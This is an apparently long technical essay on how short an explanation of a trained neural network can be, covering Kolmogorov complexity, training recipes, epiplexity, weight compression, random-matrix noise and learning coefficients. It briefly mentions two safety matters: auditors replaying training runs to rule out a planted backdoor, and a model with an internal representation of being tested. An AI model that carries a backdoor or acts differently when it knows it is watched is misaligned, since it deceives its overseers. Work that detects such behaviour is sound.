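An appendix to the paper contains a construction that suggests how much a small error might shorten an explanation. It takes a simple probability distribution over outputs, raises the probability of one long, incompressible string by a tiny amount, and lowers that of another output to compensate. Any exact program for the new distribution must be long, because one could use it to find the string by searching for the output with the raised probability. Yet using the simple distribution instead increases the average log perplexity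 by as little as one likes. Suzuki and Wang use this to show that the complexity of the true distribution is the wrong measure of an environment. But if one treats the altered distribution as a network and the simple one as its explanation, the construction also gives a case, though a contrived one, where allowing an almost undetectable average error shortens the explanation by any amount.

Suzuki and Wang conclude from their theorem that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That may be sensible advice, but the theorem supports it only if complete explanations of real models are too long to read, which the inequality alone does not establish.

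### When an explanation of one decision is informative

People often want an explanation of a single decision, such as a refused loan. Such explanations are usually short, but they may reveal little about the function that made the decision. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test of how informative they are. Before receiving an explanation, the recipient knows the decision and a class of functions that could have produced it. An explanation can rule out some of these functions, and it counts as informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions from the class can fit random labels on randomly chosen points. By this test, "the output is y" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because the recipient already knows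 the decision.

Some explanations consist of the function's gradient, which shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. The gradient and the output together determine the function if the recipient knows it is linear, but the gradient is not informative if the recipient knows only that the function is differentiable. Any differentiable function can be bent in a tiny region around the applicant's data to have the required gradient, without changing its value on any of the random points. The same is true of functions that are almost linear but have small, steep wiggles.

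SHAP, a popular method that divides credit for a prediction among the input features, depends on the function's behaviour over much larger regions. Günther and colleagues prove that it is still uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative when the depth is limited.

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. In practice, software finds such an input by local search, and for large classes of functions this is not informative either. A guarantee that no closer input changes the decision would make the explanation informative even for very large classes, because it would settle the decision for a whole region around the original input. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, since explanations can be informative about complex functions if they make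 a reliable claim about a region and not just a point. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods are appropriate for purposes such as the European Union's AI Act without such a guarantee or an assurance that the function is simple.

"Simple" here describes what the recipient knows, not the function's Kolmogorov complexity. A function with a one-line program is still hard to explain to someone who knows only that it is differentiable. Researchers who have a network's weights have already narrowed the class to a single function, so no explanation can be informative to them in this sense, even if they have no idea how the network works. The test suits loan applicants and outside auditors better than it suits people trying to reverse engineer a network.

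Günther and colleagues do not yet measure how informative an explanation is. They note that accurate image classifiers can have low curvature, meaning that their gradients change slowly. A class of models may therefore be simple enough for gradient explanations to be informative and still contain useful ones.

### What is left to measure

The theorems establish that K(f) is the minimum length of a complete explanation, but they don't determine how large K(f) is for any trained network. Researchers can lower the upper bound on K(f) by finding a shorter program that computes the same function, for example by compressing the weights or by rebuilding the network from its training code, data and random seed. Because K(f) is uncomputable, failing to find a shorter program is only weak evidence that none exists.

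For approximate explanations, we should instead measure how quickly the error falls as the explanation gets longer, on a stated distribution of inputs. Random functions and parity are opposite extremes. For a random table, each extra stored entry removes half an error on average, while for parity a single line removes every error. A real network may fall at different points between these extremes for different parts of its behaviour.

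Researchers can prove a lower bound on the length of an explanation when they control the training data. If they generate a million random facts, they know that no description of the facts is much shorter than a list of them. A network that recalls all the facts must contain about as many bits of information as the list, and so must any complete explanation of the network.

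## Short descriptions of a network that explain nothing

A few lines of code can determine every digit of π, but a person who understands them still cannot say what the 500,000th digit is without running them. Some exact descriptions of trained networks have the same limitation.

### The training recipe

The recipe for a training run consists of its architecture, code, data and random seed. The seed is a number from which the computer generates every random choice, including the initial weights. If the run is deterministic, anyone with the recipe can rebuild the weights exactly, so K(f) is at most the length of the recipe.

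Ordinary training runs can't be repeated exactly on other machines. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different chips add up long sums in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) fixed the order of every sum and computed each random number directly from the seed and a position. Others can therefore reproduce any training step of its language model bit for bit on different kinds of hardware, but training ran about five times slower than with standard software. DeepSeek also trained its large V4 model with deterministic software and reports very little slowdown (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

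The parts of a recipe vary widely in size. Open-1B's seed is 42. Training code can also be short. Willison (2025) describes nanochat, which trains a small chatbot with about 8,000 lines of code. That is roughly a third of a megabyte, not counting the general-purpose libraries it uses.

The training text is much longer than the weights. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights, or 3.2 GB at 16 bits each, and it trained on 400 billion tokens. Its vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so each token takes 17 bits to write down and the whole text takes 850 GB. The model's predictions can compress this text, but even at the end of training it needed about 3.75 bits per token. At that rate the text takes 190 GB, nearly 60 times the size of the weights. For nanochat, 24 GB of text produces about 1.1 GB of weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, also found that an exact code for the training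 data was longer than the weights in models with 100 million weights.

The recipe is therefore short only for a reader who already has the data. A public collection such as EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1* contains 8 terabytes of text, but its name takes up only a few bytes. For a reader without the text, the recipe has to include it, which makes the recipe longer than the weights it describes.

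DeepMind's AlphaZero is an exception because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its recipe contains only the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trained network nevertheless holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. If the training run is deterministic, a few pages of code describe the network completely, but reading them doesn't reveal what it learned about chess.

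A training recipe is most useful for checking where a model came from. An auditor can replay one of Open-1B's 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one. The whole run took 28 days on 48 data-centre chips, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors share the work. They could then rule out a backdoor planted with undisclosed text, but they still wouldn't know what the model had learned from the disclosed text. A reader can also change the data and retrain the model, but usually can't predict the effect on a particular answer without doing the retraining.

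### Compressed files and distilled models

A compressed weight file also has to be unpacked and run before it predicts anything. It can be harder to modify than the original, because changing one bit in a tightly compressed file may garble everything after it. It is also harder to read. Any visible pattern would allow further compression, so the shortest possible file looks like random digits.

Its length is informative even so. Qiu and colleagues use a bound from learning theory, which in its simplest form applies to a network that compresses to L bits and was trained on n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ:

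error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a network was trained on 100 million examples and compresses to a million bits, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is almost certainly no more than 6 percentage points above its error rate in training. Nobody has to look inside the compressed file to get this guarantee. It limits the expected error but not the worst-case error.

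Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", and the student may be short enough to print. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers had by 2019 compressed networks that classify photographs to about 100,000 weights. At 16 bits each, those weights take up 200 kilobytes, a fifth of a long book, but Lillicrap and Kording say that people cannot understand such networks in any meaningful sense. Researchers had not managed to compress even networks that only recognize handwritten digits into a readable form.

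Running a student takes little compute and predicts its teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, and comparing their outputs shows where the prediction fails. But editing the student doesn't change the teacher, and a circuit in the student may not exist in the teacher, since the two can reach the same answers by different steps.

Qiu and colleagues combine distillation with a recipe. The student generates numbered candidate texts from a known seed, the teacher's predictions determine which one to accept, and the student trains on that text. The accepted numbers are enough to rebuild the student, and recording them takes about one bit per weight for some of their language models. The description is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a reader. Qiu and colleagues normally calculate its length without producing it, because finding the accepted texts could take far too long.

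### Separating structure from noise

A two-part code separates the regularities in data from the details that no regularity predicts. The first part describes a model H, and the second specifies the data x given that model. The total length is L(H) + log₂ 1/P(x | H), where L(H) is the length of the description of H and P(x | H) is the probability H assigns to x.

A million random digits need about 415 kilobytes. The first part of the description, the best model, is one line, "every digit is equally likely", and the second part, which lists the digits, takes up nearly all the space. For a million digits of π, the first part is a short program that computes them and the second part is empty. If the million digits alternate between digits of π and random ones, the first part is again a short program, and the second part lists the half a million random digits in 208 kilobytes.

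The Kolmogorov structure function, the subject of Vereshchagin and Vitányi's *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, shows how the second part shrinks as the model grows. Here a model is a finite set S of strings that includes x, so picking out x takes log₂ |S| bits. For models of at most α bits, the function is:

h(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }

For the alternating string, h begins at about 415 kilobytes and drops to 208 kilobytes once α is large enough for the π program. After that, a longer model can only store random digits, so each extra bit in the model saves just one bit in the second part.

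Sophistication is the length of the shortest model at which this trade begins, at which point x looks like a random member of S. All three strings have low sophistication, because random digits have no structure beyond their range and the structure of π can be described in a few lines.

A network would have high sophistication if it contained a lot of structure that no short program could generate, but nobody can prove that a particular network does. Finzi and colleagues derive this from a theorem of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In any given formal system, no proof can establish that a specific string's sophistication exceeds a certain limit, which is often no more than a few thousand bits, about a paragraph of text.

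Sophistication also ignores running time, so AlphaZero's network has very little sophistication. Logical depth, defined by the physicist Charles Bennett, is roughly how long the shortest program for an object, or one almost as short, takes to run. Random digits are shallow because their program just prints them. The digits of π are somewhat deeper, though a laptop can compute a million of them in seconds. AlphaZero's weights may be very deep, because the short recipe that produces them takes thousands of hours on specialized chips. They would be less deep if someone found a faster program that was also short.

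### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues combine structure and running time in a measure called epiplexity. For a source of data X and a limit of T steps, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for the data within the limit. They choose the program P* that minimizes the average total length of a two-part code:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Epiplexity is |P*|, the length of the chosen program. The second term, the time-bounded entropy, is the information that still looks random to an observer with this much computing power.

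If we treat the million digits of π as a source with one possible output, an observer with enough time can run the program that computes π and finds no randomness. An observer with too little time can do no better than treat every digit as equally likely, and finds 415 kilobytes of randomness. Epiplexity is low in both cases. For AlphaZero, an observer without enough time to repeat the training needs a program that already contains the network's chess knowledge, so that knowledge counts as structure for that observer.

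Epiplexity can depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games, some with the moves before the final position and others with the position first. When the position comes first, the model has to predict the moves from their result. With enough computing power, this order gave higher epiplexity and entropy, although Kolmogorov complexity differs by at most a constant between the two orders.

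One way to estimate epiplexity with little compute is to add up how far the loss at each point in training lies above the final loss. This can greatly overestimate the information in a network. For Open-1B, the published loss figures give roughly 7 GB, about twice the size of the weight file. The code based on a teacher and student is more rigorous, but it too measures the amount of structure without showing what the structure is.

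### Explaining a network by how it learns

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the architecture, the objective and the learning rule are, for now, the right level for understanding a network, so they would not accept that this recipe explains nothing. The recipe fits into a few equations. Someone who knows it can build variants and apply them to new problems, while someone who has only the weights can do little beyond the task the network already performs.

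Their proposal resembles a two-part code, where one part holds compact principles and the other holds incompressible data. They observe that we can read a million images and labels aloud to someone without that person grasping them as a whole. They recommend the same division for the brain, where the genome limits inherited information to about six billion bits (750 megabytes), much of it redundant.

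In an early training run of Open-1B, the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights, began to grow slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues traced this to faulty code that returned zero gradients for part of the attention mechanism, while a nearby scaling factor kept growing to compensate. They corrected the code and removed the factor. Someone studying only the finished weights might have noticed an unusually large number but would not have known why it was so large.

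The learning rule is much less helpful for questions about what one trained model does. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether the model has memorized a particular phone number from its training text, or whether it adds by carrying digits or by looking up sums. Anthropic's researchers could not have learned from the rule which direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations represented awareness of being tested.

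Models trained on the same data with the same objective also differ. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data produced distinguishable patterns in the models' output. These differences shrank with further training, so the shared recipe accounts for much of what such models have in common. The remaining differences depend on choices such as the random seed, and nobody can predict a seed's effect from its value.

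Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified account of a brain's computations might help with some practical predictions. Their argument is therefore compatible with useful explanations of particular models, even if no compact account could perform a complex task itself.

### What an explanation needs besides brevity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose an Explanatory Virtues Framework for judging accounts of networks. It first requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, make testable predictions, and trace a causal chain step by step. A training recipe gives a causal chain from data to weights, but not from an input to an output. A distilled model traces inputs to outputs, but through the parts of a different network.

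Explanations that meet the conditions can still differ in quality. The framework lists about a dozen virtues and treats three as the most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes make it less accurate or more complicated. For example, a Greek myth attributes winter to Demeter's sadness when her daughter visits Hades, but one could replace the characters without changing the prediction. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis does not allow such substitutions.

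Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to a full record of a network's calculations. The record meets all four conditions and is perfectly accurate, but it is neither simple nor fruitful. It is also easy to vary, because a small change to one weight typically does not affect performance. It scores poorly on unification because it describes each input separately instead of explaining many with the same principle.

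Their formula measures fruitfulness by the probability that the explanation assigns to new data. This does not work well for complete descriptions, because a weight file would get a perfect score even if nobody understood it. A limit on computing time, like the one in epiplexity, would help distinguish a prediction that a person can work out from one that requires running the whole network.

The framework also leaves open how to measure simplicity. Possible measures include the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. By the last measure, AlphaZero's training recipe would be simpler than a chess textbook that accurately described the network's strategy, although the textbook would teach a player far more.

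## How far trained weights can be compressed

Engineers compress networks so that they need less memory and computation to run, which also shows how much of a weight file a network can do without. The four main methods are lossless coding, which stores the same weights in less space; quantization, which rounds them; pruning, which deletes some of them; and low-rank factorization, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones.

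### Lossless coding

Developers usually store a language model's weights in a 16-bit format called BFloat16. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's rough size), and seven give the remaining digits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured the Shannon entropy of each part, which is the smallest average number of bits that a code needs per value:

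H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of weights whose value in that part is v. The sign and the digits need almost all their bits. The exponent needs only about 2.6 of its eight, because trained weights have similar sizes and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. Huffman coding, which gives more common values shorter codes, reduces the total to about 11 bits per weight. This shrinks Llama-3.3-70B from 141 GB to 96 GB and leaves its outputs identical to the last bit.

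*ZipServ* (2026) reports nearly the same exponent entropy, 2.57 to 2.74 bits, in three other models, which limits this method to compressing weights by a factor of about 1.5. The limit applies to codes that treat each weight separately, so a code that exploited a pattern across many weights could compress them further.

The combined size of the 96 GB file and its decoder is an upper bound on K(f) for Llama-3.3-70B. The other three methods change the network's outputs, so they give upper bounds only on κ(δ), the length of an account that allows some error.

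### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. With b bits there are 2ᵇ of them, and the simplest method spaces them evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a group:

step = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

If the weights in a group lie between −0.3 and 0.3, four bits per weight give 16 evenly spaced values, 0.04 apart. Two bits give only −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so a weight of 0.02 is rounded to 0.1, five times its original value.

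A model with P weights stored at b bits each takes up bP/8 bytes. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file for 70 billion weights from 140 GB to 35 GB. Each group of weights also needs its own step size, and storing one 16-bit step size for every 128 weights adds about 1 GB.

An older method, GPTQ, reduces the damage by rounding weights in sequence and adjusting the remaining ones to compensate, so that each layer's outputs on some sample text change as little as possible. Later methods rotate the weights first to spread out unusually large values. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on three models. At 4 bits, the better one came within 2.3 percentage points of the original's average score on question answering. Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, lost more when generating solutions to maths and coding problems, where its score fell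 from 73.2 to 65.8. At 2 bits, all three models scored about 29% on question answering, no better than guessing, and zero on generation.

Vector quantization recovered much of the performance that the 2-bit models had lost. It rounds several weights together to the nearest entry in a shared list, called a codebook. For example, a codebook with 65,536 entries of eight weights each needs a 16-bit index for every eight weights, or 2 bits per weight. The best vector method kept about 90% of the original question-answering score in every model. On generation, it kept 51% in Phi-4-mini and 100% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Phi-4-mini's generation score also depended heavily on the sample text, and was 12.2 with web text and 37.4 with worked reasoning.

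Codebooks help because coding several weights together can bring the error closer to the limit set by information theory. If weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance σ², no code with R bits per weight can bring the average squared error below σ² · 2⁻²ᴿ, which is 0.0625σ² at 2 bits. On the rotated weights of Llama-3.1-8B, Sukthanker and colleagues measured 0.118σ² for the best set of four values and 0.080σ² for an eight-weight codebook, so only a modest improvement remains possible by this measure. But the bound applies to errors in the weights, not to errors in the function the network computes. Rotation also makes almost any matrix look like draws from a bell curve, so the resemblance is not evidence that the weights have no pattern.

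Rounding weights too coarsely can also make reasoning models write longer chains of reasoning and get fewer answers right. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in one case, 3-bit weights cut accuracy on a set of maths problems from 85.6% to 47.0%, while the average chain of reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. Some of this kind of damage is easy to undo. On harder problems from the same set, a 2-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.5%, against the original's 72.1%. When Sukthanker and colleagues penalized repetition in both models' outputs, the scores rose to 63.4% and 77.1%, so more than half of the gap had come from a tendency to repeat rather than from lost mathematical knowledge.

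The strongest result comes from the company PrismML, which converted the 27-billion-weight model Qwen3.8 27B so that every weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a scale shared by its group of weights. According to PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* (September 2026), the compressed model takes 1.76 bits per weight and 5.9 GB in total, less than a ninth of the original's size. It kept 98.2% of the original's average benchmark score, losing 3.1 points on vision and 2.7 on knowledge and reasoning, but only about half a point each on maths and coding.

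Benchmarks can miss some of the damage from compression. Zhang and colleagues cite human ratings in which even an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-405B scored slightly lower than the original on coding, 1277 against 1293.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero so that the file can omit them. It dates to Optimal Brain Damage (1989) and Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993), which estimated how much removing each weight would raise the network's error, then removed the weights with the smallest effect. SparseGPT and Wanda, two widely used methods for language models, prune in a single pass. *ROSE* (2026) explains that SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to preserve each layer's outputs, while Wanda ranks weights by their size and the strength of their inputs and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

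A pruned file has to record which weights survive. If a fraction s of the weights is gone and each survivor takes b bits, the cost per original weight is:

(1 − s)b + H(s), where H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

Removing half of the weights from the 35 GB file leaves 2 bits of values per original weight, but recording the positions of the remaining weights can add as much as 1 bit. The file therefore shrinks to about 26 GB, not 17.5 GB. Positions also take up space in models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. Dubey (2026) found in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* that zeros make up to 51.5% of the weights in such models. Storing one bit per weight to mark whether it is zero, and a second bit for the sign of each nonzero weight, takes an average of 1.485 bits per weight in the sparsest model.

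Single-pass pruning works well until about 50% or 60% of the weights are removed. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) went further by removing weights in 32 stages. Between stages, it trains a small subset of the remaining weights and uses the gradients to choose which weights to remove next. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For LLaMA-2-7B, it is 5.47 when the model is intact. With 90% of the weights removed, it rises to 1,369 under SparseGPT and 21.0 under the gradual method.

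The gradual method is a large improvement, but the pruned model is still poor. Its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60% to 39%, while models ruined by cruder pruning scored about 33%. The 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 had a perplexity of 11.7 after losing 90% of its weights. At 16 bits per remaining weight, it takes up about 18 GB. The intact 7-billion-weight version takes up 14 GB and predicts text much better, so at this size a small model is a better use of the bits than a heavily pruned large one.

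The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Sarkar cited as a reason to doubt that complexity grows with file size, also came from pruning. In the original experiments, researchers trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained it again. The smaller network often learned the task just as well, but it was a different network and made different mistakes. *The Lottery LLM Hypothesis, Rethinking What Abilities Should LLM Compression Preserve?* (2025) proposes a looser version, in which a smaller language model matches a larger one on a given task by using multi-step reasoning and external tools. Such a model would describe the original even less directly, since part of the computation would happen outside it.

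### Low-rank factorization

A weight matrix with m rows and n columns contains mn numbers. Low-rank factorization replaces it with the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, which together contain r(m + n) numbers. For a given rank r, singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the product closest to the original.

*SkipCat* (2025) points out that replacing a square matrix with two rank-r factors saves space only when r is less than half the number of rows. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million entries, and so do its two factors at rank 4,096. At rank 1,024, the factors have a quarter as many. The method works well only if relatively few directions account for most of what the matrix does.

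A weight matrix may be simpler in coordinates other than its original ones. Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *SigmaScale*, lowered the effective rank of matrices in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by learning scaling factors for their rows and columns. Even so, low-rank methods have compressed models much less than quantization has. *Beyond Variance* (2026) calls removing 40% to 50% aggressive, and reports that ordinary SVD at that level preserves factual knowledge poorly, though it preserves grammar.

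### Which abilities fail first

Studies disagree about what compression damages most. *UniComp* (2026) reports that reasoning declines while scores on knowledge tests stay fairly stable, but *Beyond Variance* reports that factual knowledge suffers most.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, attribute much of the disagreement to scoring. A model that guesses gets 25% to 50% on a typical multiple-choice test but close to nothing on a test that requires an exact written answer, so scores on the second kind of test have further to fall. Nine of the 13 published rankings they could recompute shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format.

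They then damaged eight models in seven ways, including random noise, random deletions, two pruning methods and GPTQ, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. The share of a model's ability on a task that remained was roughly e⁻ⁿʰ, where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. For example, if damage leaves 80% of the ability on a task with n = 1, it leaves 0.8⁴ = 41% on a task with n = 4. Within each model, compression weakened abilities in nearly the same order as random damage did, with a median correlation of 0.875.

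Damaged models failed early on tasks where the intact model had given the right answer only a small lead over the best wrong one. Fragility was roughly inversely proportional to the square of this lead. The models also got rare facts wrong before common ones. Rarely mentioned capitals went wrong first, usually replaced by a more frequently mentioned city. Strict formats made failure more likely. When damaged models had to write an answer twice, most of their errors broke the required format, but 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer.

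This order doesn't hold for every compression method or task. Under GPTQ, different models lost abilities in almost unrelated orders, and long tasks such as coding and multi-step reasoning had no consistent place in the order. For short factual answers, however, the result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's worry that simplified accounts lose the long tail of edge cases.

### How training affects compressibility

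If a network stores more information as it trains, rounding its weights should do more harm. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this pattern in experiments with 465 small language models. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens and then rounded to P bits, the increase in loss was approximately:

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

Here C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the data, with a and b similar in size. The damage therefore grows with the number of training tokens per weight, and exponentially as the number of bits falls. Beyond some amount of data, further training makes the rounded model worse, even though the original keeps improving. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same trend.

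Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the explanation. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training. In the 3-billion-weight model SmolLM3, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens and jumped only when the learning rate fell. They also trained 160-million-weight models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and rounding did similar damage to all of them once the learning rate had fallen. Averaging the weights of several finished models reduced the damage.

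These experiments are strong evidence that the learning rate accounts for much of the trend, though in an even smaller model the damage still grew slowly with more data. They also show that tolerance to rounding is a poor measure of how much a network has learned, because it depends on how steeply the loss rises around one particular set of weights. Another set could perform equally well but tolerate rounding better.

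Some developers therefore train with coarse weights from the start, so that the network can adapt to them. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a 2-billion-weight model trained with only −1, 0 and +1, which did much better than larger models rounded to similar precision after training. However, *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) cites a comparison of models with up to 8 billion weights, in which spending about 90% of training at full precision before switching to coarse weights gave better results than using coarse weights throughout.

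A network with coarser weights needs more of them to perform as well, so halving the bits per weight saves less than half of the total bits. Kumar and colleagues found that a model with N weights, trained at P bits each, performs like a full-precision model with N(1 − e^(−P/γ)) weights, where γ is another fitted constant. For a fixed file size, this formula predicts that many coarse weights perform better than fewer precise ones. They tested it only down to 3 bits, but *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) fits a similar law to low-bit models with up to 3.9 billion weights.

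### From smaller files to shorter explanations

At the rates that researchers have reached, most of them on smaller models, 70 billion weights would take up the following space:

| Method | Bits per original weight | Size | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 140 GB | |
| Lossless coding | about 11 | 96 GB | Identical outputs |
| 4-bit rounding | 4 | 35 GB | Loss of 1 to 2 points on question answering |
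| Vector codebook | 2.26 | 20 GB | About 90% of question answering and 51–100% of generation kept |
| Removing 90%, survivors at 16 bits | 2.07 | 18 GB | Accuracy on seven tasks down from 60% to 39% |
| Values −1, 0 and +1 | 1.76 | 15 GB | 98.2% of average benchmark score kept |

The best of these rates shrinks the file about ninefold, to 15 GB, which is as long as 15,000 books. A description short enough for a person to read, at a few megabytes, would have to be tens of thousands of times shorter than the original file, which would require far more redundancy than compression has revealed.

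But these results do not rule out a much shorter description. All these methods start from the existing weights and try to preserve their effects, so they can miss a short program that computes the same function in another way. For example, the hand-built 140 GB parity network would still take up gigabytes at one bit per weight, although a short program can compute parity. Later methods have also passed the limits of earlier ones. Models simply rounded to 2 bits per weight did no better than guessing, yet PrismML later used fewer bits per weight with little loss.

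Compressing a network does not necessarily make it easier to understand. Quantization leaves just as many weights to explain, and some of the detail it removes may be noise that no explanation needed to cover. Rotating the weights mixes the coordinates of the residual stream, which spreads any meaning a single coordinate had over many. In a codebook, one index determines eight weights, whether or not their roles are related. Pruning does remove connections, but a 70-billion-weight model pruned by 90% still has 7 billion weights, and the usual methods choose which weights to keep based on their effect on the outputs, not on readability.

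## Telling learned structure from the noise of initialization

At under two bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model still takes up 15 GB, but an explanation may not need to cover all of it. Training starts from random numbers, and some of that randomness survives in the finished weights. Other details of the weights could change without affecting any output. Several methods try to separate both from what the network has learned.

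### Details that do not affect the output

Some changes to the weights leave the output the same for every input. Two neurons in a layer can swap places if their connections move with them. A layer of 10,000 neurons has 10,000! possible orders, so a weight file uses log₂(10,000!) bits, about 15 kilobytes, to record an arbitrary choice. If a neuron passes on positive sums unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, doubling all its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also has no effect, so each neuron's scale is one more arbitrary number. Rotating the residual stream is a third such change, and specifying a rotation of 8,192 coordinates takes about 34 million numbers.

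In a 140 GB model with 100 such layers, these three symmetries account for only about 70 MB, or 0.05% of the file. An explanation that left out only this redundancy would be almost as long as the weights.

Other freedoms depend on what a particular network has learned. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the output depends on two weights, u and v, only through their sum, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, if a neuron stays inactive on every test input, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output, until some new input activates it.

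The randomness left over from initialization is harder to remove. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues point out in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) that random values are incompressible, so an ordinary compressor has to keep them all. When they compressed the weights of small networks with bzip2, the file size hardly changed during training, although the networks' behaviour changed completely. No general procedure can decide whether a piece of information is random, so every method for filtering out noise must assume something about what noise looks like or which errors are acceptable.

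### Comparing a weight matrix with random noise

Random matrix theory describes what a matrix of pure noise looks like. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretching factors along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Take a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, and fill it with independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, nearly all its singular values lie between two limits:

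ν₋ = σ(√n − √m) and ν₊ = σ(√n + √m)

For a matrix with 1,024 rows, 4,096 columns and σ = 0.02, the limits are 0.64 and 1.92. A singular value of 5 in a trained matrix of this size almost certainly came from training.

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applied this comparison to trained networks and treated departures from the law as evidence of structure. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) argued that a large fraction of the weights stays random and that relatively few large singular values hold what the network learned. If that were true of language models, an explanation could leave out most of each matrix.

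*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found many outliers in the query matrices of BERT, Pythia and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. These matrices help determine which tokens an attention head uses. The attention-output matrices, which return the heads' results to the residual stream, stayed much closer to noise. To check that the outliers reflected learning, the paper compared each matrix's singular directions with the directions in which its inputs vary most. In one BERT matrix, the overlap for outliers exceeded 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical. A random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions would have a best match of only about 0.1.

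Some of these outliers were singular values below the lower limit. In Pythia, their directions came to match the data only late in training. Removing small singular values made predictions worse, and much worse if the model had first been fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task). Low-rank factorization discards the smallest singular values first, so it can remove learned structure along with noise.

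The limits are also uncertain for real networks. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise level from the median singular value, but describes the resulting threshold as approximate because trained weights are not independent draws from a normal distribution.

A more basic problem with treating everything inside the limits as noise is that singular values alone can't distinguish weights the network ignores from weights it uses but that have no pattern. The singular values of a matrix filled with random phone numbers would follow the law too, although each number might be a fact the network needs. Random starting values can also become useful when the rest of the network adapts to them. Deleting them would then damage the network, but a description could replace them with the seed that generated them.

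### Counting effective parameters

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, starts from the loss, the average error that training tries to reduce. Consider all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. If the network needs precise values for most of its weights, this region shrinks quickly as ε falls. If many weights can vary freely, it shrinks slowly. For small ε, its volume is approximately:

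V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, and m is a whole number that matters much less than λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposed as a measure of a network's complexity. If the data fix all d weights, each contributes a half, so λ is d/2. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss contributes nothing, and one in which the loss rises only with the fourth power of the distance contributes a quarter. The example with the sum u + v has two weights, but its λ is a half, the same as for a single weight fixed by the data.

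Researchers can calculate λ exactly for very small networks. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studies a network that represents six features in two dimensions. When the arrangement of the represented features changes from a pentagon to a hexagon, the new solution fixes three more parameters, and λ rises from 7 to 8.5.
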